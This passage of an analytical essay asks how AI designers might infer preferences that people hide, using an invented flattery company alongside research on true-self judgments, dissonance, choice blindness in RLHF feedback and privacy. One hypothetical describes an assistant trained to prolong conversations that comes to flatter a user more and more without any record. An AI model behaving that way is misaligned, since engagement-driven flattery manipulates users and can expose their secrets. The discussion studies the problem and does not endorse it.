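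In *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, Lee and Feldman (2025) repeated both studies with 803 Americans after registering their plans in advance. On average, participants attributed 2.7 of four good changes to the true self and 2.1 of four bad ones. In a story about a police officer, about 79% attributed a change for the better to the true self, while about 50% did so for a change for the worse. The pattern reversed in a story about a boss, with 44% for the good change and 59% for the bad one, so people do not always think the best of others.

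In the second study, participants rated on a nine-point scale how much each change expressed the person's true self. Some changes were meant to appeal to liberals, such as a sexist becoming egalitarian, and others to conservatives, such as an atheist becoming religious or a gay person becoming heterosexual.

| Participants | Average rating, liberal changes | Average rating, conservative changes |
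|---|---|---|
| 414 liberals | 6.1 | 4.9 |
| 218 conservatives | 5.6 | 6.6 |

Each side saw more of the true self in the changes it was expected to favour. The effect was much larger than in the original study, possibly because Lee and Feldman let people call themselves independent, which may have left firmer partisans in the other two groups. The sorting of the stories was also rough. It counted a greedy person becoming generous as a liberal change, though many conservatives would surely approve of that.

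Knobe's *Experimental Philosophy and the Notion of the Self* describes the case closest to concealment, which comes from the third study by Newman and colleagues. Participants read one of two stories about a man called Mark. In one, Mark is an evangelical Christian who teaches that homosexuality is a sin and helps others resist it, but is attracted to men. In the other, he is a secular humanist who teaches people to overcome prejudice against gay people, but feels disgust towards them. In both, he openly admits the conflict. The participants had to say whether his belief was part of his true self.

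If people located the true self in considered beliefs, they would say yes to both stories, and if they located it in spontaneous feelings, they would say no to both. Knobe reports that liberals tended to place the Christian's true self in his attraction and the humanist's in his belief, while conservatives did the reverse. Each group chose the part of Mark that it considered morally good. The evidence for this result is thinner because Lee and Feldman did not repeat the study. They left it out partly because it involved religion, which they regarded as a sensitive and fast-changing subject in the United States.

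Cullen's *When do circumstances excuse?* (2018) used a similar story. Mark, who believes he should stay celibate, has a bad fight with his father, shares a bottle of wine with his friend Bill and sleeps with him. Cullen recruited 403 people and analysed the 364 who passed the comprehension checks. Participants rated eight explanations of what Mark did. Those with more favourable attitudes to gay men were more inclined to accept explanations such as Mark being gay (a correlation of 0.32) and less inclined to blame circumstances such as his new friends (−0.45).

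People with different attitudes might also have different factual beliefs about how easily circumstances change someone's behaviour. Cullen tested this in another experiment by varying how much participants believed Mark's behaviour depended on his situation. These beliefs had no clear effect on which explanations people preferred in either the United States or India, which makes it less likely that the disagreement was mainly about facts. In a later experiment, both liberals and conservatives attributed support for the rival ideology more to people's surroundings and less to the people themselves.

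These experiments concern how observers think about a true self, not whether one exists, and they did not ask anyone to estimate a hiding rate. But the same pattern seems to affect judgements closer to the annotators' task. *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) links this pattern to beliefs about what a person values. White and Crandall (2022) find that people call "authentic" what they agree with but feel they cannot express. A designer who holds an unpopular opinion might therefore too readily believe that others secretly share it.

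The flattery company's estimate could depend heavily on its choice of annotators. Suppose 250 people deny liking flattery but keep it on at home. Annotators who think it healthy to enjoy praise might decide that 200 of them really like it, while annotators who dislike vanity might decide that only 50 do. Adding the 200 people who said they like flattery gives an estimate of 40% from the first panel and 25% from the second. Both panels could be careful and consistent, and high agreement within a panel would show only that its annotators shared an outlook. Flattery is less divisive than religion or sexuality, so the real difference might well be smaller.

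### What a language model infers by default

A company might hope to avoid these disagreements by having a language model make the inferences, and it has a commercial reason to try. *PACIFIC* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether knowing someone's personality helps a model predict what they will prefer, using the standard Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). On an existing four-option multiple-choice test, accuracy was 46% with no information about the user, 68% with five of the user's preferences on other subjects that reflected a mixture of traits, and 82.5% when all five reflected the trait relevant to the question.

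In real conversations, nobody has labelled the traits, so a system has to infer them. Zhao and colleagues asked Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small language model, to infer traits from statements of people's preferences in 200 samples. A preference for routine over novelty, for example, indicates low openness. The model identified all the "high" traits but only 0% to 40% of the "low" ones, depending on the trait. Overall accuracy was 54.5%, so if high and low traits were equally common, the model recognised about 9% of the low ones.

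Zhao and colleagues attribute this to social desirability bias, a tendency to favour descriptions that sound good. They suggest that RLHF taught the model to treat low scores as negative and to avoid attributing them to users. As evidence, they note that the model was about 86% accurate when it labelled the possible answers to a question instead of a user's preferences, so it could often recognise low traits when it wasn't judging a person.

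The explanation is plausible but not established. A model that simply answered "high" whenever a person was involved would produce nearly the same results. The model also apparently rated people high in neuroticism, or proneness to anxiety, even though that is unflattering. Comparing the same model before and after RLHF would help distinguish the explanations. The study used only one small model for this test, and the study's preferences were synthetic, so no real person was hiding anything.

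Whatever the cause, such a pattern would act as a concealment model that nobody chose. Suppose 400 of 1,000 users like flattery and say so freely in conversation. If the company's model treats this liking as an unflattering trait, and detects only 9% of people with such traits, it will find 36 of the 400. A perfect detector would give the same result if 364 of them had hidden their taste completely. A model with the opposite tendency, perhaps one trained on gossip or fiction about secret longings, could find hidden desires in people who don't have them.

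### A detector and a rare desire

Even a detector that works fairly well can be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose 5% of the company's 1,000 users would like the assistant to insult them, which is more embarrassing to admit than wanting flattery. A detector that reads their conversations catches 80% of these users and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. It will flag 40 of the 50 who have the desire and 95 of the 950 who don't, so only about 30% of the 135 people it flags have the desire.

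The flag is informative because it raises a user's chance of having the desire from 5% to 30%. But anyone who called the detector "80% accurate" and assumed every flagged user liked insults would be wrong about 70% of them, because the desire is rare. If 40% of users had it, the same detector would be right about 84% of the people it flagged.

To interpret a flag, the company therefore needs to know how common the desire is. It can't learn that from a survey if people hide the desire. It could estimate it from the number of flags but, as with the lie detector, the result depends heavily on the error rates the company assumes. In the table, the detector is assumed to catch 80% of those who have the desire and to flag 135 people in total.

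| False-flag rate | Share of users who have the desire | Share of flagged users who have it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11% | 67% |
| 10% | 5% | 30% |
| 13.5% | 0% | 0% |

The error rates of a detector that is usually right differ by only a few percentage points from those of one that has found nothing. The company would have to measure its error rates on people whose desires it already knew, and for a taboo desire, most of them would be open about it. People who hide the desire may write more guardedly, and people who lack it may raise the subject for other reasons, such as curiosity or a joke.

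### When a denial counts as a confession

Suppose the company asks the 135 flagged users whether they would like the assistant to insult them. The 95 without the desire say no, and so do half of the 40 who have it. Of the 115 who say no, 20 have the desire, so a denial lowers the chance that a user has it from 30% to about 17%. If all 40 had denied it, the chance would have stayed at 30%.

By the rules of probability, if one answer to a yes-or-no question would raise the chance that a user has a desire, the other must lower it. A denial is evidence of the desire only if people who have it are more likely to deny it than people who don't, and in that case a yes is evidence against it. A designer who already suspects these users may take a no as a sign of shame, and the shame as a sign of the desire. This is a mistake if the designer would also have taken a yes as evidence of the desire.

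The manner of a denial could still be informative. People with something to hide might deny it more angrily than others, and a company could check this in cases where it knew the truth. But if an angry denial makes the desire more likely than a denial alone would suggest, a calm one must make it less likely. A designer who attributes anger to defensiveness and calm to practice treats both as signs of concealment, so the respondent cannot deny the desire and be believed.

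Designers can make almost the same mistake without breaking any rule of probability. In the flattery survey, suppose they assume that 80% of people like flattery and that three quarters of those people deny it. A no then lowers the chance that someone likes flattery only from 80% to 75%, because the designers' starting assumptions allow a denial to change their estimate very little.

Philosophers of science have argued over a similar difficulty in Sigmund Freud's psychoanalysis, which explains much of behaviour by desires that people repress. Karl Popper held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would refute it, and he used psychoanalysis as a leading example of a theory that fails this test. *The Degeneration of Popper's Theory of Demarcation* quotes his claim that Freud's theory "simply does not have potential falsifiers".

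The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum thought that Popper had identified the wrong fault in Freudian psychoanalysis (*Popper's fundamental misdiagnosis of the scientific defects of freudian psychoanalysis*, 2009). Freud claimed, for instance, that repressed homosexuality develops into paranoia, which seems testable. If he was right, we might expect paranoia to become less common where gay people have less reason to repress their desires. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, Grünbaum explains that his core objection is that Freud's evidence fails to support the main parts of his theory of repression, not that the theory is untestable.

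Sass (1998) finds Grünbaum's criticism of Popper one-sided. He accepts that the claim about paranoia may produce refutable predictions, but says that many of Freud's other claims clearly do not. I think this is the most useful position for judging a designer's claims, because it considers them one at a time. The claim that some people who say no are hiding a desire is nearly impossible to refute, since someone not yet examined could always be hiding one. The claim that users flagged by a detector are much more likely than other users to have the desire can be refuted, but it may still rest on poor evidence, which was Grünbaum's complaint.

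Success can also be poor evidence that designers were right about people's hidden desires. *The "Tally Argument" and the Validation of Psychoanalysis* (2022) sets out a classic charge against Freud, which Grünbaum repeated. If something other than insight into repressed desires can explain why patients improve, their improvement does not show that the desires were there. Similarly, suppose the company starts flattering 100 people who said no, and 70 of them give the assistant higher ratings. Those ratings would not by themselves show that the 70 had a hidden taste for flattery. The new version might also be more patient or give longer answers, and people who dislike flattery might rate it higher for those reasons.

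To make a claim that people hide a desire refutable, the designers need to say what result would count against it before they see the data, and to include people about whom they make no such claim. The company could offer a private trial of an insulting mode to the 135 flagged users and to 135 unflagged users chosen at random. If its stated error rates are right and everyone with the desire keeps the mode on, about 40 of the flagged users and one or two of the others should keep it on. The company could announce before the trial that it will abandon the detector unless at least five times as many flagged users as unflagged users keep the mode on.

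The company could still insist that the flagged users were too ashamed to keep the mode on even in private. No experiment can prevent that claim, but critics could point out that it breaks the company's own rule. Even a successful trial would only support a claim about flagged users as a group, most of whom would still lack the desire. The company would also have to assume that keeping the mode on reflects what someone wants rather than a lapse they regret.

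### The case against taking everyone at their word

Taking every answer at face value is also a designer's choice. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 respondents like flattery and 200 of them deny it. A company that takes everyone at their word will misread those 200, while one that treats every no as a hidden yes will misread the 600 who answered truthfully. Taking people at their word produces fewer errors, but all of them affect people who felt a need to hide what they like.

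A designer's decision about which desires people hide may not matter much with flattery, but it matters more when people hide because the truth is dangerous. A developer might ask people living under a repressive government whether they would like an assistant to discuss criticism of their leaders. The list experiments collected by Blair and colleagues suggest that people sometimes overstate their support for such governments when asked directly. If most people say no out of fear and the developer believes them, it will build an assistant that suits the government and describe it as what users asked for. Those who wanted something else can't easily object, because objecting would reveal what they had hidden.

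The same reasoning applies to someone whose family reads their messages or whose employer can see what they ask. A system that always takes a no at face value will serve people who can speak freely better than people who can't. Its designers may not notice, because the people it fails are the least likely to complain.

Designers still have a good reason to start from what people say. If a system takes answers at face value and misreads someone, that person can correct it by answering differently, but someone who honestly says no to a system that discounts denials has no better answer to give. This advantage depends on how safe it is to answer differently. An honest yes about flattery is only briefly embarrassing, so I think the company should normally believe people who say no. Where people could lose their jobs or their freedom by saying yes, a no is much weaker evidence, and a designer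 who ignores the danger has misjudged the setting, even though the system has recorded every answer accurately.

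## Whether a hidden preference survives once people believe what they say

People who hide a preference for long enough may lose it. In *Private Truths, Public Lies*, Kuran argues that hiding a preference convincingly also means hiding the facts and arguments behind it. Someone who pretends to favour trade quotas has to offer reasons for quotas and keep quiet about the reasons against them. If most people do this, criticism of quotas disappears from public discussion, and anyone who relies on that discussion has little reason to want anything else. Living Economics says that thoughts that were once "unthinkable", because people who had them seemed uncivil or immoral, may eventually become "unthought".

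Much of this change happens between generations. Parents who dislike an institution but never say so raise children who hear only good things about it. The children then sincerely express the views their parents were faking. Kuran expects this mostly where people get their knowledge from one another, little information arrives from outside, and no dissenters remind people of the alternative. He thinks it less likely where people learn from personal experience.

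By that standard, a liking for flattery should be hard to eliminate, because a woman who has never heard anyone defend flattery can still notice that a compliment felt pleasant. But if she has learned to call that feeling weakness, she may never realize that she likes being flattered.

### Lying, self-deception and losing the desire

Suppose Adam, Ben and Carl all tell the flattery company that they dislike flattery, which their parents taught them to despise. (All the people and figures in the flattery examples are invented.) Adam knows he enjoys it and is lying. Ben enjoys it too but avoids noticing. He keeps a flattering assistant switched on and tells himself he is only testing it. Carl enjoyed praise as a small boy but is now indifferent to flattery.

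Most methods of correcting for concealment are designed for people like Adam. A survey that protects his anonymity might get him to tell the truth. It wouldn't change Ben's answer, because Ben believes it, and it shouldn't change Carl's, which is correct.

Kuran's two definitions of a private preference can give different results for these men. By the secret-ballot definition, only Adam has a hidden liking for flattery, since Ben and Carl would vote no. By the definition that removes social pressure, the result depends on which pressure we imagine removing. Without the pressure of today's interview, Ben and Carl would still say no. If they had never felt any pressure, even as children, both might say yes, but that would credit Carl with a preference he doesn't have.

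### Whether people come to believe what they say

Kuran's account would be more convincing if saying something insincere could change the speaker's mind. Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, tested this with 71 male students at Stanford. Each student spent half an hour putting spools on a tray and another half hour turning pegs. The experimenter then offered some students $1 and others $20 to tell a woman, apparently the next participant, that the tasks had been fun. Afterwards, an interviewer who did not know what anyone had been paid asked the students to rate the tasks from −5 (extremely dull) to +5 (extremely enjoyable). The average was −0.45 among students who were not asked to lie, −0.05 among those who got $20 and +1.35 among those who got $1.

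Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance explains why the smaller payment had the larger effect. People feel uncomfortable when they know that they have said something they don't believe, but less so if they had good reasons for saying it. If D is the total weight of the thoughts that clash with the statement and C the total weight of those that fit it, the discomfort depends on

D / (D + C).

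If D is 1, raising C from 1 to 4 lowers this ratio from a half to a fifth. A student paid $1 has a much weaker excuse for the lie than one paid $20, and can feel better by deciding that the pegs were quite interesting.

The experiment had only 20 students in each group after Festinger and Carlsmith discarded 11 others, seven from the $1 group and four from the $20 group. Some of these had refused the job or told the woman that the tasks were boring, so the remaining students may have been easier to persuade. The ratings were also reported preferences. A student who had just lied for a dollar might have stuck to his story to avoid looking foolish, although the researchers tried to prevent this by presenting the interview as a separate study by the psychology department.

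Later researchers usually varied how free people felt to refuse, instead of how much they were paid. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, repeated this version in 39 laboratories in 19 countries, with 4,898 participants. Students wrote arguments for an unpopular policy at their university, usually a rise in tuition fees. The experimenters reminded some that they could refuse and simply told others to begin. A third group wrote about other topics.

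Reminding students that they were free to refuse made almost no difference to their support for the policy. Support afterwards averaged 2.60 among students who heard the reminder and 2.66 among those who did not, a standardised difference of −0.03. Both groups supported the policy more than students who had written about something else, who averaged 2.14; the standardised difference between the reminded group and these students was 0.26. Among students who had also given their opinion in an earlier session, support rose by about 1 point in both groups that argued for the policy and by about half a point in the group that wrote about something else.

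Critics replied that the students who were told to begin had not felt forced. These students rated their freedom to decline at 4.44 out of 9, so they too may have felt responsible for what they wrote. In *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024), members of the replication team point to nine earlier studies in which the "low choice" group felt even freer, yet researchers had taken the results as support for the theory. The team claims only that it failed to reproduce the main result of one widely used method, not that it disproved dissonance theory.

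It is also unclear why arguing for the policy changed anyone's opinion. Students who argued for it felt more uncomfortable and conflicted than the third group, as dissonance theory predicts. But among the reminded students, those who felt worst supported the policy least afterward, which is hard to reconcile with a theory in which discomfort drives the change. The students may instead have found some of their own arguments persuasive. That explanation would fit Kuran's theory well, because it is also about which arguments people come across.

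The results offer Kuran only modest support. A few minutes of writing moved the students' opinions slightly, but most remained firmly opposed, and the researchers measured the change right afterwards. Testing his claim properly would take an experiment lasting decades, which nobody has run.

### The case for a preference that persists

Martin's parents also taught him to despise flattery, and he sincerely says he dislikes it. Yet when an assistant flatters him, his shoulders drop, his messages get longer and he stays in the conversation. He could be like Ben, who likes flattery but can't admit it to himself, or like Carl, who has some leftover reflex.

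People who think that Martin secretly likes flattery need three premises:

- a desire can last even though the person no longer acknowledges it
- it shows itself in reactions that the person doesn't control
- those reactions are evidence of what the person wants, and not just of how his body responds

The sudden fall of the communist governments in 1989 supports the first premise less than it seems to. In *Now out of Never* (1991), Kuran argues that East Europeans who suppressed their dislike of the regime misled everyone, including themselves, about whether an uprising could succeed. People who despised their government but thought it invincible misjudged their chances, not their own preferences, so they were in Adam's position rather than Ben's. The revolutions therefore show that knowingly hidden preferences can last for years, but they are much weaker evidence about preferences that people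 have hidden from themselves.

Psychologists have looked for more direct evidence with implicit tests, which measure how quickly people respond instead of asking what they think. The best known is the Implicit Association Test, which Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz introduced in 1998. In a version about flattery, Martin would sort words using two keys. Words about flattery would share a key with pleasant words in one round and with unpleasant words in another. If he was faster with the pleasant pairing, the test would record a favourable association.

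Some researchers interpret such an association as an attitude that the person can't or won't report. Arkes and Tetlock objected in 2004, in a debate about racial prejudice, that a person may have learned an association from the surrounding culture without agreeing with it. Martin might link compliments with smiling faces because films do. The same person can also get noticeably different test scores on different days.

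The scores may not be hidden from the people who produce them. Hahn and colleagues reported in *Awareness of Implicit Attitudes* (2014) that participants could predict their own results quite accurately. In a 2019 review of nearly 500 studies, Forscher, Lai and colleagues found that procedures which changed people's scores did not reliably change their behaviour. If the scores measured a hidden desire that drives behaviour, we would expect behaviour to change with them more consistently.

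Even a perfectly reliable test would not establish the third premise. People who hate being tickled still laugh when someone tickles them. Martin may relax because flattery means that nobody is about to criticise him, in which case a calm and neutral assistant would have the same effect. The company could check this by giving him one. If he relaxed only when the assistant flattered him, it would be more plausible that he likes flattery, but his relaxing could still be a reflex that he would be glad to lose.

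### Preferences that people construct when asked

Another possibility is that Martin has no settled preference about flattery for anyone to recover. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked people to compare a bet with a good chance of a small prize to one with a poor chance of a large prize. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. Choosing and pricing both measure which bet a person prefers, yet they systematically gave opposite results.

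In *The construction of preference*, Slovic (1995) concludes from results like these that people often construct their preferences as they answer. He asks in what sense preferences exist if different methods put the options in a different order. Simon (2008) repeats a comparison common in this field, that preferences are more the product of architecture than of archaeology. A company that tries to uncover what Martin really wants would then be looking for a preference that its own questions helped to create.

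The argument assumes that every reasonable method would find a settled preference if there were one, which may be too strong. Two inaccurate thermometers can disagree about the temperature of a room, and people might likewise have firm preferences that each method distorts in its own way. Slovic also says "often", not "always", and almost everyone would rather keep a finger than lose it, however a researcher asks the question. The constructive view is most plausible for unfamiliar or finely balanced choices. Martin has been hearing about flattery since childhood, so the view may fit him less well.

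Experiments on choice blindness show that people sometimes mistake a choice they never made for their own. In the original study, people picked one of two faces, and the researchers secretly swapped it for the other before asking for reasons. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that participants spotted only 13% of the swaps as they happened, and that many confidently explained choices they hadn't made. When the experiments covered moral and political opinions, participants noticed between a third and a half of the reversals. Wu also cites evidence that the swaps can have lasting effects. People later favoured the face they wrongly believed they had chosen, and reversing their answers on political issues shifted how they intended to vote.

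Wu ran a similar experiment on the kind of feedback that developers use to train AI systems. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI answers and wrote down reasons for some of their choices. Four times per person, the page that asked for reasons presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. People objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps. One participant had chosen a reply explaining that Lucifer's title "morning star" comes from the planet Venus. When shown the rejected reply, which called Lucifer himself a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

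"Unchallenged" is a better word than "unnoticed". In a questionnaire afterwards, nine people described the swaps although they had not objected to any of them. The written reasons point the same way:

| What the written reason referred to | Share of the 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| The participant said that the answer was the wrong one | 9% |
| The answer that the participant had originally chosen | 34.5% |
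| The answer that Wu had substituted | 21% |
| Neither, because the reason was too vague | 35.5% |

The results give both sides some support. In about a third of cases, people defended the substitute with reasons that fitted their original choice, so part of that choice had survived. In about a fifth, they built a new justification from an answer they had rejected moments earlier. Wu used language models to sort the reasons into these groups and then checked the results by hand, though some cases must have been hard to classify.

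The study is weaker evidence about Martin than the 91% figure might make it seem. People who compare two answers about the morning star may not care much which is better, and a person can forget a choice that never mattered to them but hold on to one that does. The page also showed only one answer, so participants could not look back at the other.

Wu made each swap after the person's original choice was on record, so the experiment also doesn't show that 91% of ordinary training data is unreliable. In a separate test, Wu found that deliberately reversing 10% of the choices in a large set of training data lowered the usual measure of a reward model's accuracy by just 0.9 percentage points. If people's choices do depend heavily on the circumstances in which they choose, developers could easily miss it.

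A rater can also construct the same preference the same way every time, so the consistency tests that catch careless answers would not detect that it was constructed.

### Endorsed preferences and informed preferences

Philosophers have tried to say which of a person's conflicting wants should count, whether or not it is hidden. Harry Frankfurt, in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), pointed out that people have desires about their own desires. One of his examples is an addict who hates his craving for a drug. Frankfurt held that the addict identifies with the wish to be free of the drug, and that the craving is in an important sense not his own.

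On this view, Martin's reactions are almost irrelevant. Suppose he learns that he relaxes when flattered and says, "I wish I didn't." He has then rejected his liking for flattery, so a company that wants to give him what he endorses should not flatter him. The view could also change the result for people who lie. If Adam is ashamed of his taste and would gladly be rid of it, he has hidden a desire he doesn't endorse.

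Gary Watson asked in *Free Agency* (1975) why a desire should have more authority because it is about another desire. Martin's contempt for his own pleasure came from his parents, and he had no more say in it than in the pleasure. We could ask whether he endorses the contempt, but then we could ask the same about that endorsement. Frankfurt later answered that the questions can stop once a person is wholehearted, meaning that no conflict remains about where they stand. This ends the regress, but it also means that the more thoroughly parents or governments shape a person's attitudes, the more firmly those attitudes count as the person's own.

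In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton argued that what is good for a person depends on what a fully informed version of them would want for them as they are now, rather than on what they happen to endorse. He described a traveller called Lonnie who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse. If he knew everything about his body and situation, he would want his actual self to want clear fluids.

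The company could use this to question Martin's upbringing. Perhaps his parents told him that people who enjoy flattery become vain and friendless. An informed Martin might want his actual self to enjoy a compliment if they were wrong, but he might not if they were right or if flattery would make him worse at judging his own work.

Nobody can interview the informed Martin, and there may not be just one version of him. David Sobel argued in 1994 that some experiences can't be combined in one mind. Someone who knows vividly what it is like to live among flatterers can no longer know what it is like never to have done so, and the order in which they try the two lives may affect which they prefer. Anyone predicting what an informed Martin would want is therefore likely to rely on their own ideas about flattery, much as observers tend to identify a person's true self with whatever they themselves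 approve of.

### Preferences shaped by constraint

Some philosophers look at how a preference arose. Jon Elster took the title of his 1983 book, *Sour Grapes*, from the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. People who lower their hopes to match what they can get may report being satisfied. Elster thought their satisfaction was not a good reason to leave them as they are, because the lack of options produced it. He distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to want less.

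Martha Nussbaum applied a similar idea to poverty and the treatment of women. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), she describes a woman who carried bricks for years, was paid less than men, and did not see this as a wrong. Nussbaum concluded that a just society can't rely on what people say they want. She proposed judging people's situation against a list of things everyone should be able to do and be, such as living in good health and having control over their surroundings.

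Serene Khader accepts that some preferences deserve scrutiny but objects to treating the people who have them as unable to think for themselves. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), she argues that many of these people are making reasonable trade-offs. A woman who eats less than her husband may know that she is hungry but also that a quarrel could leave her homeless. Khader is suspicious of a preference if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, if it arose in bad conditions, and if the person would probably give it up in better ones. Even then, she thinks outsiders should work out with the person what to change.

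These views differ about Martin. If he came to despise flattery because nobody ever praised him, Elster could call it sour grapes. If his parents praised him often but taught him to distrust excess, he has had an ordinary moral education. Khader would probably not question his answer in either case, since a person can flourish without flattery. She would be more concerned about someone who learned never to ask for help or never to criticise an official.

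A rule that discounts preferences people owe to their upbringing would discount nearly every preference. The people who said yes to the survey may have had parents who praised every drawing. To discount Martin's no but accept their yes, the company would have to judge which upbringings are harmful, and that is largely a judgment about what is worth wanting.

### Purifying preferences

Economists face a version of this problem whenever people's choices depend on seemingly irrelevant details, such as the order of the dishes in a cafeteria. A common response is to treat these effects as mistakes and reconstruct what people would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) call this "preference purification" and argue that economists who do it implicitly model a human being as a rational agent trapped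 inside a psychological outer layer. In this model, the inner agent's preferences don't vary with the setting.

Martin may have no single preference underneath his errors. Even if he never made an error of logic and knew all the relevant facts, he might enjoy a compliment on a bad day and find it cloying on a good one. Neither reaction is a mistake in reasoning, so correcting his reasoning would not tell the company which one to keep. To get a single preference, the company would have to decide that his mood should not matter, and correct reasoning does not require that.

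The philosopher Daniel Hausman defended a form of purification against this criticism. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden acknowledge in their reply, *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), that he does not fully endorse the approach they were attacking.

A later defence, *The Econ within or the Econ above*, drops the inner agent. It relies on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, rather than procedural rationality, which concerns how the person reasons. On this account, purifying someone's preferences means making them coherent, without assuming that a coherent set already existed underneath. This is a better account of what purification could be, but coherence alone does not determine which attitude Martin should give up. His attitudes would fit together if he stopped despising flattery or if he stopped enjoying it.

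### How each position changes the correction

Suppose the company learns everything about its 1,000 respondents. The 200 who said yes like flattery and are happy to. Another 100, like Adam, said no but know that they like it and are privately content with their taste. Another 150 are like Martin, and the remaining 550 dislike flattery in every sense. The company also learns that 60 of the 150 would want to enjoy flattery if they had full information, and that nobody else's view would change. Even with all these facts, the company still has to decide what to count.

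| What the company counts | How it treats the 150 | Share who like flattery | Hiding rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A latent liking that shows in people's reactions | All 150 like flattery | 45% | 56% |
| The preference that people endorse | None of them do | 30% | 33% |
| The preference they would have with full information | 60 of them do | 36% | 44% |
| Only preferences free of distorting constraint, if this upbringing counts as one | It leaves them out | 35% of the other 850 | 33% |
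| The preference that a way of asking produces | It depends on the method | No single figure | No single rate |

In the last row, the company takes the constructive view. It might get 20% from the original survey, 30% from an anonymous form that people trusted, and 45% from ratings made just after a flattering conversation. It could report all three figures, but it would have no reason to call the first two distorted versions of the third.

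Better evidence about concealment would not help the company choose a row. If a sensor confirmed that Martin's pulse slows when the assistant flatters him, someone who counts latent likings would feel vindicated, while someone who counts endorsed preferences would accept the reading but point out that Martin still wishes his pulse didn't slow. The no-free-lunch theorem leaves the same kind of gap, but here people can agree on how Martin came to have all of these states and still disagree about which one is the preference.

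Evidence can still correct mistakes within a row. If Martin turned out to relax with any assistant that didn't criticise him, the company should stop counting him as having a latent liking. If he had never thought about his reaction and was pleased when he noticed it, he might come to endorse it.

A company that only wants to predict how long Martin will stay in a conversation can avoid this choice, but one that claims to give people what they want has to say which sense of "want" it means. It has to decide this before looking up how often people hide the preference, because whose denials count as hiding depends on what counts as having the preference.

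## Whether to respect a wish to keep a preference hidden

Adam enjoys flattery and knows it, but he told the company's survey that he doesn't. Suppose the company has good evidence that he lied. He also has a second preference, which is that nobody should find out about the first. A company that wants to give people what they want has to take both into account. (All figures about the company and its users in this section are invented.)

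### Inferring, storing, disclosing and acting

The company could decline to infer whether Adam likes flattery, to record the conclusion, to reveal it to anyone, or to act on it. An assistant could notice that Adam enjoyed a compliment, compliment him again, and keep no record after he closes the window. If the company instead keeps the conclusion on file but never uses it, a hacker or a new owner could still read it. The company could also infer nothing itself but sell his conversations to an advertiser that infers his preference.

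A system can act on a preference without inferring it in the ordinary sense. Wachter and Mittelstadt's *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* repeats an example of a shopping trolley that suggests products based on its contents and how fast the customer is pushing it, without identifying the customer. Similarly, an assistant trained to prolong conversations might come to flatter Adam more and more, although no file states that he likes flattery. A promise not to infer hidden preferences would be of little use to Adam if it allowed this.

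Acting on a preference can also disclose it. Suppose Adam shares his screen in a meeting and the assistant calls his draft brilliant. His colleagues think that 40% of people like flattery, and they know that the assistant adapts to its users. If it flatters 90% of those who like flattery and 10% of those who don't, his colleagues should multiply the odds that he likes it by

0.9 / 0.1 = 9.

The odds rise from 2:3 to 6:1, or from 40% to about 86%. The compliment reveals Adam's preference because the assistant rarely compliments people this way unless they enjoy it. If it flattered everybody in meetings, or nobody, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and his colleagues would learn nothing.

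The American retailer Target used purchase records to work out which customers were pregnant. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) cites this as one of the most publicised examples of companies discovering something intimate from such records. In the 2012 New York Times article that made the case famous, Charles Duhigg described a father who complained that Target was sending his teenage daughter coupons for baby clothes, and who then found out that she was pregnant. Duhigg also reported that Target began mixing such coupons with offers for unrelated goods, such as lawnmowers. That would have made the coupons less revealing to others in the house, but it also kept the women from noticing what Target had worked out.

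### The case for restraint

In his 1998 essay *Concealment and Exposure*, the philosopher Thomas Nagel defends the convention of leaving some things unacknowledged, even when everyone knows them. According to Metapsychology's *Concealment And Exposure*, the American news media were then following every detail of President Clinton's sexual relationship with Monica Lewinsky. In one of Nagel's examples, an author meets a critic who has recently panned his book, and they talk stiffly about property prices. If either mentioned the review, they would have to deal with it there and then, and they would probably quarrel. Nagel also thinks people need parts of their inner life to be free from observation, because some feelings would wither or become distorted if others could inspect them.

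The first of these arguments mainly concerns acknowledgement, so it restricts the company less than one might expect. Adam's colleagues may already suspect that he enjoys praise. If the assistant gushed over him in a meeting, it would force them to react to that preference. If it knew about the preference but kept quiet in front of others, it would respect the convention, although Adam might still feel that it had intruded.

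Reticence also has a drawback that Kuran's theory helps to explain. If everyone who likes flattery keeps quiet about it, the taste will continue to seem rare and embarrassing. The company could reduce the embarrassment while still respecting Adam's secret by running a survey that protects individual answers and publishing an estimate of how many people share the taste.

In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Nissenbaum (2004) proposed that privacy depends on the norms of particular settings, such as medicine or friendship. In her later article, she explains that privacy in this sense lets information flow freely as long as the flow is appropriate, so it isn't the same as secrecy. Judging whether a flow is appropriate requires knowing whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is, and on what terms it is shared, such as that the person it is about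 consents or that the recipient keeps it in confidence.

Adam may not mind if the assistant knows about his taste, as long as his colleagues and employer don't. A company that asked only whether the information was "sensitive" would miss that he cares about who knows it.

Nissenbaum also considers what a setting is for. Patients who fear their medical information will reach the wrong people may lie to their doctors or avoid them, which endangers other people's health as well as their own. The company has a similar selfish reason for restraint, since users who expect exposure will hide more. But the purposes of a setting don't always favour the individual. Nissenbaum accepts that doctors may sometimes have to pass information to public health officials against a patient's wishes to contain a disease.

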